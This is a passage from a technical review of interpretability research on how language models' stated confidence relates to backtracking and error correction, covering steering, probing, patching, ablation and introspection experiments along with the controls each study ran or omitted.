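Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations about a guessing game. A player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and the user replies only "+1" or "-1". At some point the player discovers the rule, and every paragraph from then on satisfies it. The first of these might be "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Once the dash is there, success is certain. The value axis is the difference between the activations after and before the point where the paragraph satisfies the rule, averaged over the conversations. At layer 21, the axis separated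 the two parts of the paragraph with an AUROC above 0.95 for 25 new rules. But the tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so the axis might partly encode position, which makes the tests on other tasks more informative.

Qwen wrote ten solutions to each of 455 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Of these 4,550 solutions, 1,584 contained a backtracking phrase. The researchers measured how closely Qwen's activations aligned with the value axis. Alignment was lower in solutions with backtracking than in those without, including when the researchers compared the same stretch of tokens. It dropped sharply just before the backtracking phrase.

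They also compared the axis with Qwen's assessment of its own answers. After a solution, they asked "Do you think your answer is correct?" and sampled the reply 100 times. Alignment with the axis in the last ten tokens before the reply distinguished solutions that Qwen mostly endorsed from the others with an AUROC above 0.75.

Adding the axis to the activations made Qwen less likely to backtrack and more likely to say that a partial solution would reach the right answer. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. When the question asked whether the answer would be incorrect, adding the axis made "yes" less likely, so the steering didn't just favour the word "yes".

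The value axis therefore affects both backtracking and a form of self-assessment. This assessment is a yes-or-no verdict, which is closer to error detection than to a confidence rating, although the share of "yes" replies provides a graded measure. The two effects are consistent with a single state underlying both behaviours, but the researchers steered every token, including the question, so steering could have affected each behaviour separately.

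The axis doesn't seem to represent correctness as such. In a test on code, correct programs scored clearly lower on it after the researchers shortened every variable name to a single character, although this doesn't make a program wrong. The axis separated working programs from ones with real bugs less well than it separated the original programs from the renamed ones. After Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen to prefer a random word, such as "keyboard", using that word also raised the value. When told to use the word in its code, the model wrote fewer explanatory comments, as it did when steered towards high value.

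This is consistent with a general tendency to continue, which may depend only partly on whether the work is right. Jiang and colleagues measured how often steering made Qwen backtrack, but they did not measure how often the backtracking corrected an error.

### From stated confidence to backtracking

Cheng and colleagues tested the link most directly, because they built their direction from models' stated confidence. After each answer the model proposed, they added the start of a sentence rating the model's confidence in that answer from 0 to 9. They then averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

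This stated confidence was only weakly related to whether the model stopped at that proposal. The rank correlation was 0.15, out of a possible maximum of 0.59 because stopping is a yes-or-no outcome. In responses that ended on a wrong answer, the correlation was 0.01.

To build the confidence direction, they took 100 proposals with high stated confidence and 100 with low, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations at the end of the confidence sentence. Directions from the five datasets were very similar, with cosines of at least 0.85. Asking for a rating from 1 to 100, or for "low", "medium" or "high", gave similar results.

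The experimenters then removed the confidence sentence and added the direction at the last token of the proposal. They measured the probability that the next token was a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But". For comparison, they built a commitment direction by subtracting the average activations at earlier proposals from those at final ones. The table gives the changes in backtracking probability for the best version of each direction on 500 test proposals.

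| Model | Direction | Backtracking probability, direction subtracted | Backtracking probability, direction added | Stated confidence, direction subtracted | Stated confidence, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | +0.36 | −0.22 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | +0.26 | −0.30 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | +0.42 | −0.22 | −3.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | +0.40 | −0.24 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
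| R1 Distill 32B | Confidence | +0.40 | −0.34 | −5.2 | +0.9 |
| R1 Distill 32B | Commitment | +0.43 | −0.38 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The confidence direction changed both the rating and backtracking, while the commitment direction changed backtracking but had much less effect on the rating. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028. Plausibly, an internal state that influences the confidence rating also influences whether the model backtracks, and the commitment direction affects the next word more directly. The logit lens supports this in Olmo, where the commitment direction promotes the start of the tag that closes the reasoning and suppresses words like "However", while the confidence direction promotes "flawless" and suppresses "questionable".

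The text contained no confidence number when the experimenters steered the proposals, so a written number can't explain the change in backtracking. We would expect this change if confidence reports and error correction depended on a shared state, and it's more direct evidence for this than the Gemma experiments, which didn't test whether steering the confidence direction changes correction. Written doubt also has an effect, as it did in Theron's experiments. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a final proposal with a hedged one, such as "Perhaps the answer is X", the share of responses that ended soon afterwards fell by 16 to 18 percentage points.

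The evidence for a shared state still has gaps. The researchers chose the best dataset and layer separately for each measure, so the vector that moved backtracking most differed from the one that moved the rating most. The high and low groups also came from different problems, so the direction may partly encode difficulty. The paper controls for position, because stated confidence tends to rise during a response. A direction computed from groups with nearly matched positions kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. Comparing activations on the same question, as Miao and Ungar do, would similarly control for difficulty.

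Cheng and colleagues also caution that steering doesn't establish how much a model uses the confidence direction in ordinary reasoning. At full strength, the vector they added was as long as a typical activation. Without steering, activation along the direction had a rank correlation with stopping of 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, but about zero in R1 Distill, where the highest possible correlation was 0.87. In all three models, proposals with higher activation along the direction were less likely to be followed by a backtracking word, with correlations from −0.46 to −0.68.

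In Olmo and Qwen, the direction predicted stopping better than the stated rating did, and the difference was largest in responses that ended with a wrong answer. Models can also stop without being confident. Some responses ended with the model writing that it had spent long enough on the problem and would go with its current answer.

### Repairs, losses and overall accuracy

In the next experiment, the models continued from each of the 500 proposals four times while the experimenters steered every new token for the rest of the response. After proposals that the model had originally followed with another, raising confidence reduced the number of further proposals by 2.0 to 6.2 per response, depending on the model, and shortened the response by 1,323 tokens on average. Lowering confidence added 3.3 to 6.0 proposals and 2,511 tokens.

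Accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points in any model, partly because the researchers picked steering strengths that left it nearly unchanged. When they lowered Qwen's confidence twice as strongly, its accuracy fell by 41 points. Large steering strengths often made the models write until they reached the length limit without giving an answer.

At moderate steering strengths, accuracy barely changes because most responses contain only one distinct answer. If a model proposes 107 nine times, steering it to backtrack less may cut this to three times, but the final answer is still 107. Steering can affect accuracy only in the remaining cases, where the model has another answer to switch to.

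Cheng and colleagues examined those cases separately. They took wrong proposals on problems the model had answered correctly in at least one response, and right proposals on problems it had answered wrongly in at least one. The table shows how often the continuations corrected the wrong proposals and abandoned the right ones.

| Model | Repaired, confidence lowered | Repaired, no steering | Repaired, confidence raised | Lost, confidence lowered | Lost, no steering | Lost, confidence raised |
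|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 18.5% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 17.5% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 13.1% | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| R1 Distill 32B | 18.8% | 16.8% | 13.7% | 12.7% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.3% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 8.9% | 6.9% |

Lowering confidence led to 15 more repairs in 744 continuations from wrong proposals and 15 more losses in 652 continuations from right ones. Raising it prevented 24 repairs and 13 losses. Repairs and losses therefore mostly rise and fall together, and their effects largely cancel out.

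Signal detection measures make this clearer. Suppose a model accepts a proposal if it ends on the same answer. Without steering, the three models together accepted 91.1% of these right proposals and 76.3% of the wrong ones, so

$$d' = z(0.911) - z(0.763) \approx 1.35 - 0.72 = 0.63.$$

With confidence lowered, $d'$ was also 0.63, and with confidence raised it was 0.60. The criterion $c$ moved from −1.03 to −0.90 when confidence was lowered and to −1.18 when it was raised. Steering changed how readily the models gave up an answer but had little effect on how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

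One would expect this if the direction represents commitment. But steering adds the same vector to every proposal, so it could shift the models' bias even if the direction also carried information about correctness. Removing the direction and checking whether $d'$ falls would be a better test. The effects are also small, and four continuations from the same proposal aren't independent, so the difference between lowered confidence and no steering could be due to chance.

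Doubt may be more useful earlier in a response. When the experimenters steered models toward slightly higher confidence from the first token, responses became 8% to 20% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. When they waited 5,000 tokens before steering, responses were only 3% to 10% shorter, but accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of normal. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early steering makes models overconfident at steps that shape the rest of the solution.

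### Probes for correct intermediate answers

Even if a model's stated confidence and its backtracking both follow commitment, its activations might still contain information about correctness. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in six reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each response at marker words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract and grade the answer in each piece. They then trained small probes, many of them linear, to predict whether each answer was right, using the last-layer vector at the end of its piece.

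On competition mathematics, the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached an AUROC of 0.84. It transferred well to school mathematics (0.83) but poorly to logic puzzles (0.63). Even a probe trained on logic puzzles reached only 0.67 on them. The probes were well calibrated on the kind of problem they were trained on, with calibration errors mostly at or below 0.1.

The experimenters used the probe to stop the model once its current answer seemed likely to be right. With a threshold of 0.9, the model kept its accuracy of 88.6% and wrote 19% fewer tokens. At 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer and its accuracy was 88.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but don't fully use this information when deciding whether to continue.

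Like the probes that Yuan and colleagues trained, this one may mainly detect difficulty. If most responses repeat one answer throughout, as Cheng and colleagues found, the labels mainly distinguish problems the model can solve from problems it can't. A probe for difficulty could also save tokens, by stopping the model early on easy problems and letting it continue on hard ones. Comparing the probe's scores for right and wrong answers within the same response would show whether it detects correctness or mainly difficulty.

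Predictions made before the answer appears raise the same issue. Zhang and colleagues' probe could predict correctness from the first tenth of a piece of reasoning with about 65% accuracy, compared with 79% at its peak. They present this as evidence that the model looks ahead, but an estimate of the problem's difficulty would be available just as early. Accuracy is also a poor measure here. About 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would do almost as well as the probe at its best.

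Cheng and colleagues showed that their confidence direction can cause backtracking, but not that it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues used probes to find a signal that predicts correctness, but they didn't steer along it or compare it with the confidence the models state.

### Changing an answer without writing

Some models reason without producing intermediate text. One of them, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its activations through the same four layers many times before it answers. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so its final layers can turn the activations after any pass into token probabilities. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) used these probabilities to track the model's preferred answer over 30 passes on 260 four-choice questions.

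Backtracking meant that one answer led for at least three passes in a row, then another led for at least three and became the final answer. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, Huginn first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". Such switches occurred in 32% of cases. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

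Cui and Ye interpret this as error correction, in which a quick match of meanings gives way to more careful judgement. But only 52% of Huginn's switches were to the right answer, and the paper's breakdown of abandoned answers includes only wrong options. Nearly half the switches therefore seem to have replaced one wrong answer with another.

Cui and Ye also report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking, and say the model is more accurate because it revises. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two groups may contain different questions. If backtracking cases ended on the right answer 52% of the time and the 34% is a relative difference, the other cases were right about 39% of the time. The ones Huginn got wrong might be questions on which it never considered the right answer.

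Huginn's switches show that a model can change its answer without writing any marker of doubt. They resemble Fleming and Daw's postdecisional case, in which further processing can overturn a first choice. The researchers read Huginn's preferences from token probabilities and never asked it to state its confidence. Since Huginn can produce text after any number of passes, they could ask for a confidence rating after each pass and test whether the rating falls before the preferred answer changes.

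## How the probes and interventions are checked

Most of the evidence on how confidence reports relate to error correction comes from probes, patches, steering and ablations. Any of these can give a positive result when the network doesn't use the signal, or a negative result when it does. Controls exist for most of these mistakes, but researchers haven't applied them consistently.

### What a successful probe can hide

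The probe for successful correction in Gemma had far more weights than errors to train on. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones. Kumaran and colleagues therefore penalised large weights and scored the probe only on cases it had not been trained on.

If the test set is small, a probe can still do well by luck. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of two models and trained probes to tell altered runs from normal ones. Each probe was trained on 144 activation vectors and tested on 48 new ones. The probes were right 95.8% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral 7B. Ferrara then shuffled the labels and retrained each probe 200 times. The shuffled probes averaged about 50%, but roughly one in twenty scored 62.5% or more, so a score of 60% on this test could easily have been luck.

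The control task, an older method, can expose a probe that merely recognises its inputs, which shuffling doesn't. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, such as always 1 for "Sydney" and always 0 for "Melbourne", and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. If this new probe does nearly as well as the one trained on the real labels, the original probe's success may come from recognising words.

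A baseline that uses only surface features serves a similar purpose. Such baselines performed almost as well as the full probes on Gemma's corrections and on Goel and colleagues' planted errors. Much of the probes' success may therefore not depend on evaluating the answer.

The position of a control also matters. In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues probed the third token of the question as a control, and the probes there did no better than the behavioural measures. This control is easy to pass because the token comes before the answer and most of the question. Their confidence study used a harder control, the colon just before the answer, where the vector already reflects the whole question.

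New test cases are most informative when they cover different subjects from the training cases. If Yax and colleagues had not tested the models on held-out topics, they might have wrongly concluded that the models had learned to predict their own accuracy in general.

### Removing what the probe found

None of these controls shows whether the network uses the information. Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test this. The researcher first trains a probe with weight vector $w$, then removes that direction from each activation vector:

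$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Removing the direction a probe uses makes that probe fail, but a new probe may find the same property in another direction, so the researcher repeats the procedure until no linear probe succeeds. If the model's behaviour then changes more than it does after removing equally many random directions, the network was probably using something in the removed directions. It may not have been using the property being tested, because other properties may share those directions. A null result doesn't rule out that the network uses the property, since the network may also encode it in a way that no linear probe can detect.

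None of the studies described here removed the directions that predict stated confidence and then counted how many errors the model corrected. McKenzie and colleagues did something close to this when they removed 26 features from Llama and counted restarts, with random features of similar activity as the control. Miao and Ungar also removed directions, but they then tested another probe, not the model's stated confidence.

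### Features with a causal role

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, give a practical reason to care whether a network uses the information that can be read from it. They tried to predict whether a model's output would be correct on tasks including symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following. Their two methods start from a mechanism that researchers have already identified in the network. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the network computes the mechanism's key variables on a given input. Value probing reads the values of those variables and predicts correctness from them.

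For a question about capitals, the country might be one such variable. If replacing the model's internal representation of Australia with that of France changes the answer from "Canberra" to "Paris", the model is using the variable as the mechanism requires, and the answer is more likely to be right.

Both methods predicted correctness well on inputs like those used to fit them. On unfamiliar inputs, they did better than methods that ignore the causal role of the features. This suggests that some probes may transfer badly partly because they rely on features that correlate with correctness in one dataset but play no part in producing the answer.

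Gemma's correction probes could be a case of this. Their performance fell to about chance when Kumaran and colleagues transferred them between the trivia and sentence-pair tasks, and the directions for the two tasks were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity at most 0.027). Those probes used the post-answer position, which does have a causal role in error detection. So using a causal position isn't enough if the probe relies on some other feature of the vector there. The remedy is also hard to apply to trivia because it requires a known mechanism, and nobody has worked out how Gemma evaluates a trivia answer.

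### What a patch carries with it

Patching restores everything in a vector, so patching Gemma's post-answer vector couldn't rule out that the effect came from a copy of the answer stored there. The null result at the next token shows that not every undamaged vector near the answer helps, but it doesn't narrow down what the effective vector contains.

Swaps between trials are more informative if some donors come from the same confidence class as the recipient, because those swaps show how much foreign content alone disrupts the rating. Suppose a model rates its confidence in an answer at 0.90. The rating falls to 0.85 with a post-answer vector from another high-confidence trial, and to 0.65 with one from a low-confidence trial. The 0.05 drop measures the disruption from foreign content. The additional 0.20 drop depends on the donor's confidence, or on something that varies with it.

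In Kumaran and colleagues' swap experiment, the half with low-confidence recipients provides weaker evidence than its size suggests. Gemma gave only 221 suitable low-confidence ratings, so the experimenters sampled with replacement to get 400 recipients, and many questions must have appeared more than once.

### Steering outside the normal range

A steering vector can change a report just by disturbing the network. This risk grows with the vector's length, which in these studies ranges from a small fraction of a typical activation's length to its full length.

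One check compares steered activations with natural ones. The stronger steering in Gemma failed this check because it turned the post-answer vector by up to about 7 degrees, twice the angle that separates most natural vectors. Even steering that passes could produce unnatural activations, because a vector can have a normal length and angle and still combine features that never occur together.

In their backtracking experiments, Ward and colleagues used random directions of the same length to test whether any push would have the same effect. Ferrara argues that equal length makes this control too easy to pass. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions that the network uses, so it disrupts the model less than a meaningful vector of equal length. Ferrara instead adjusted the random direction until it changed the model's next-token probabilities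 as much as the real intervention did. Ferrara measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the divergence was 0.231 for the random direction and 0.234 for the intervention. In Mistral 7B, it was about 40% too high for the random direction. A similar control for the confidence experiments would use a random vector strong enough to change the model's ordinary predictions as much as the confidence vector does.

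Dose-response curves provide another check on steering experiments. If a model's confidence rating depends on some direction, weak steering along it should change the rating slightly, and the change should grow with the steering strength. Kumaran and colleagues found effects in Gemma at four strengths, the weakest of which was half the lower strength in the main experiment. An effect that appears only under strong steering is more likely to come from disrupting the model. Cheng and colleagues saw such disruption when they doubled the steering strength in Qwen and accuracy collapsed.

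### Why removing a part may change nothing

Ablations have the opposite weakness, because other parts of the network can compensate for what was removed. Suppose two positions each hold a score of 3 for rejecting "Sydney". A later layer takes the higher score, and the model rejects the answer if that score is above 1. Ablating either position alone leaves the other's score of 3, so the model still rejects the answer.

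| Removed | Score the later layer uses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | Reject |
| First position | 3 | Reject |
| Second position | 3 | Reject |
| Both positions | 0 | Accept |

An experimenter who removed one position at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this mistake in Gemma by removing the last answer token and the newline together.

In this example, the other components don't change in response to the ablation. But researchers have reported self-repair, in which later components change what they do after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. If a network can do this, a small effect might greatly understate how important the ablated component was. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews this work and challenges how researchers have interpreted it.

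### Self-repair as a counterweight

Removing one component of a model can make a later component seem to repair the damage, even if the later component follows the same rule throughout. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score for a verdict, and a later component always subtracts half of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 1.5. If an experimenter removes the first component, its 3 points disappear, but so does the later component's subtraction of 1.5. The score therefore falls by only 1.5, as if the later component had repaired half the damage.

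Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. To distinguish it from a backup that switches on after damage, they weakened a component gradually. A counterweight should respond in proportion at every step, while a backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level.

They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then gives the dose

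$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it favours neither verdict, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement.

Ordinary ablations don't control this dose, so the same ablation can have very different strengths on different pairs. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -2$, which pushes the neuron well past its value for the false statement. For a pair with values 5 and 4, setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -9$. Replacing the activation with an average of 4 is neutral for the first pair ($\lambda = 0$) but a complete reversal for the second ($\lambda = -1$).

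Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict at different doses. Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of a unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core. Units with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ are counterweights, and units with a positive slope pass the core's signal on. Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In Gemma 2, one unit's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the experimenters weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

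The lines fitted to results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden switch in these units, but not strong evidence for an exact straight line, because the new doses lie between the old ones and, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, other smooth curves could also fit.

They conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, but their evidence is limited. They studied one kind of verdict at one position, and chose the later units because those units' weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. In GPT-2 Small, on a different task, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. Other kinds of compensation may exist elsewhere.

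If they're right, a small ablation effect isn't always an underestimate. In the example above, removing the first component lowers the score by 1.5, which is exactly its net contribution in the intact network. The result is misleading only as a measure of the component's direct contribution.

A counterweight alone probably can't explain Gemma's ablation results. With fixed proportional responses, removing the newline vector should change the verdict by the same amount whether or not the last answer token is intact. At layer 27, however, removing the vector hardly changed $d'$ when that token was intact and lowered it sharply when the token was missing. The comparison is rough, because $d'$ is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts and needn't change in proportion to the scores behind them. Still, the pattern looks more like two copies of a signal than a counterweight alone.

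The argument about doses applies more to studies that set components to zero. When Lee and colleagues zeroed three attention heads, the Countdown model rejected solutions it had found correct. If zero lies on the "no match" side of those heads' normal range, the intervention supplied evidence against a match as well as removing evidence for one. Moving the heads step by step from their values on a successful attempt to their values on a failed one would avoid this problem.

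### Planting a state and asking about it

When Gemma writes "80%" after "Sydney", a researcher can check whether Sydney is the capital, but not whether "80%" faithfully reports anything inside the network. Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating an internal state themselves and asking the model about it, because they then know what the correct report would be.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adopts four criteria from earlier work by Lindsey for calling a model's report of its internal state introspective. The report must describe the state correctly (accuracy) and depend causally on it, so that changing the state would change the report (grounding). This influence must stay inside the network (internality), which excludes cases where a model notices something odd in its own earlier text and reports a problem. The report must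 also come from an internal representation of the state, rather than translate the state directly into words (metacognitive representation).

The first three apply easily to confidence reports. Steering Gemma's post-answer vector tests grounding by showing whether the rating changes. Theron's planted percentages act through the text, so they can't establish internality. The fourth is the hardest to test, because a vector that only makes the words "Almost certain" more likely would also change the rating.

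### Finding an injected concept

Zou and colleagues showed models ten numbered words. In some runs, they added a vector for an unrelated concept to the activations at one of the ten positions. The model had to give the number of that position or answer "none". The text was the same with and without the injection. The researchers took the answer from the model's scores for its first output token, so the model couldn't use anything it had already written.

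The experimenters built each concept vector by taking the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about dogs" and subtracting the average activations over many words. The table gives the results for labels 0 to 9 in order. For the last column, they changed the text instead of the activations, replacing one of the ten words with the concept's name.

| Model | Right position, concept vector | "None", no injection | Right position, random vector of equal length | Right position, concept word in the text |
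|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 96.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 70.0% | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 93.3% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The concept vectors were far easier to locate than the controls, but performance depended on the format. When the digits were shuffled, Llama located only 35.7% of injections and answered "none" on only 4 of the 30 prompts without an injection.

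Zou and colleagues argue that the random vectors rule out a general anomaly detector, which should respond to any large disturbance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they used every random vector they drew but kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best from a large vocabulary. Vectors of equal length can also differ in impact, as Ferrara points out. Random vectors that disturb the models' predictions as much as the concepts do would make a better control.

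They also found sets of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, called "gate" heads, that influence whether the model reports a position. Copying these heads' outputs from an injected run into a normal run made the model report positions more often, and copying them from a normal run into an injected run made it answer "none" more often. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had less effect. One or two "router" heads in a later layer influence which position the model names.

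The most informative test patched in gate outputs from a run with an injection at one position and router outputs from a run with an injection at another. All three models named the position from the router's donor run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate's donor run in only 3% to 5%. This kind of patch separates two signals much better than restoring a whole vector does, because the donor runs differ only in where the injection was.

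The models often answered "none" when gate outputs came from a normal run, even if router outputs came from an injected run. Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, since information about the position wasn't enough to produce a report. But a simple threshold on the strength of some features would produce the same pattern without any representation of the model's own state. The experiment is good evidence of accuracy, grounding and internality, but weaker evidence of metacognitive representation.

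### Reports that stay at chance

Ferrara reached a more negative conclusion with eight models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While the models worked on questions from twelve standard benchmarks, Ferrara altered their activations, mainly at layer 16, and then asked the models whether their computation had changed. Sham runs used the same questions without any alteration, a necessary comparison because a model may say "yes" either way. Zou and colleagues cite Hahami and colleagues (2025), who found that injections made models more inclined to say "yes" in general, which can look like detection.

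The reports separated altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.5007 across 11,216 pairs from the two models Ferrara studied most closely. Ferrara puts any real advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. The probes described earlier detected the alteration in the same two models, with no errors on the test set at layers 20 and 24. The information was therefore still present in later layers, but the models' answers didn't reflect it.

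To show that the method could detect a successful report, Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered and 400 sham examples. The trained model then correctly classified all 100 new alterations and all 100 sham runs. Few null results in this field include such a check. However, the model was trained on only one kind of alteration at one place, so the test could still miss a weaker or more varied ability.

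The very narrow bound is weaker evidence than it looks, because about two thirds of the pairs came from Qwen, which answered "no change" almost every time. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 regardless of what it could detect. Ferrara also left out unreadable replies, and counting them as no evidence of a change moved $d'$ from about 0.004 to −0.12. The safe conclusion, which is also Ferrara's main point, is that these reports were useless for detecting the alterations.

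Qwen's stated confidence was more informative than its verdict. The model reported lower confidence in "no change" after a real alteration than after a sham one, and this confidence separated altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. Stated confidence can therefore vary with an internal change while the verdict stays the same, which counts against a tight link between confidence and verdict, at least for this task. However, the lower confidence may not reflect an evaluation, since any disturbance might make a model write lower numbers. A comparison with the matched random direction would help to settle this.

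The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zou and colleagues told the models what kind of injection to expect, and chose the concepts, layers and strengths that gave the best results. Ferrara didn't select alterations for how easy they were to report. When Zou and colleagues used random vectors, their models did badly too. Models can probably report some internal changes under favourable conditions, but this ability doesn't extend to internal changes in general.

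### How an injection differs from a mistake

These artificial states are very different from a natural error. Zou and colleagues injected vectors three to six times as long as the activations they modified, and did so in the network's first few layers. When a model writes "Sydney" by mistake, nothing has been injected, and its activations may be entirely normal for that model. The answer is wrong only because it doesn't match the facts. A mechanism that detects unusual activations could therefore catch an injection but miss a confidently held false belief.

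A model's failure to report an injection is also poor evidence that it can't detect its errors. In Ferrara's tests, Qwen2.5-7B couldn't report when its activations had changed, but in Kumaran and colleagues' error-detection study the same model distinguished its right trivia answers from its wrong ones with a $d'$ of 1.63. To judge an answer, a model needs access to what it knows about the question, but it may not need a record of how it produced the answer.

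Experimenters could make a planted state more like a natural one by running the same question with the answer "Canberra" and with "Sydney", then moving the post-answer vector from one run to the other. Both vectors would be natural, and the question would be equally difficult in both runs. If the stated confidence, the verdict and the second answer all matched the donor run, the case for a shared state would be much stronger than it is now. The experimenters would still have to rule out that the vector had only copied the donor's answer, for instance by testing whether the effect remains when the donor run uses a different wrong city that the model rates as highly as "Sydney".

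### Controls by study

In this table, a study passes a control if the outcome supports the study's main interpretation. The last column gives the most important missing test for the link between confidence and correction, or for the study's own claim.

| Study | Passed | Failed or mixed | Not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence | Neighbouring token; same-confidence swaps | Stronger steering left the natural range; ablation had no effect in Magistral | Swaps within one question |
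| Kumaran and colleagues, error detection | Neighbouring token; joint ablation | Correction probe didn't transfer between tasks | Same-class swaps; corrections after patching |
| Miao and Ungar | Contrasts within one question | Steering across datasets was weak in Qwen | Effect on error correction |
| Yax and colleagues | Held-out topics, for consistency | Held-out topics, for accuracy | Prediction of another model's consistency |
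| Goel and colleagues | Held-out problems and error types | Embedding-layer baseline was high | Same number as right and wrong value |
| Lee and colleagues | Random heads, a weak control | Rankings disagreed on how many heads matter | Scores after right and wrong attempts |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Random heads | Attention left its normal range | Ablation of the consistency heads |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Random features of similar activity | Features unrelated to mismatches also mattered | Effect on stated confidence |
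| Ward and colleagues | Five alternative vectors | Random noise also increased "Wait" | Effect on error correction |
| Jiang and colleagues | New rules; reversed question | Shorter variable names lowered the value | Effect on error correction |
| Cheng and colleagues | Matched positions in the response | Strong steering cut accuracy in Qwen | Contrasts within one question; removal of the direction |
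| Zhang and colleagues | Transfer to school mathematics | Transfer to logic puzzles | Comparison within one response |
| Zou and colleagues | Random vectors; concept words; random heads | False reports in Llama | Random vectors of equal impact |
| Ferrara | Shuffled labels; model trained to report | Impact matching worked in one of two models | Stronger observers that read only the text |
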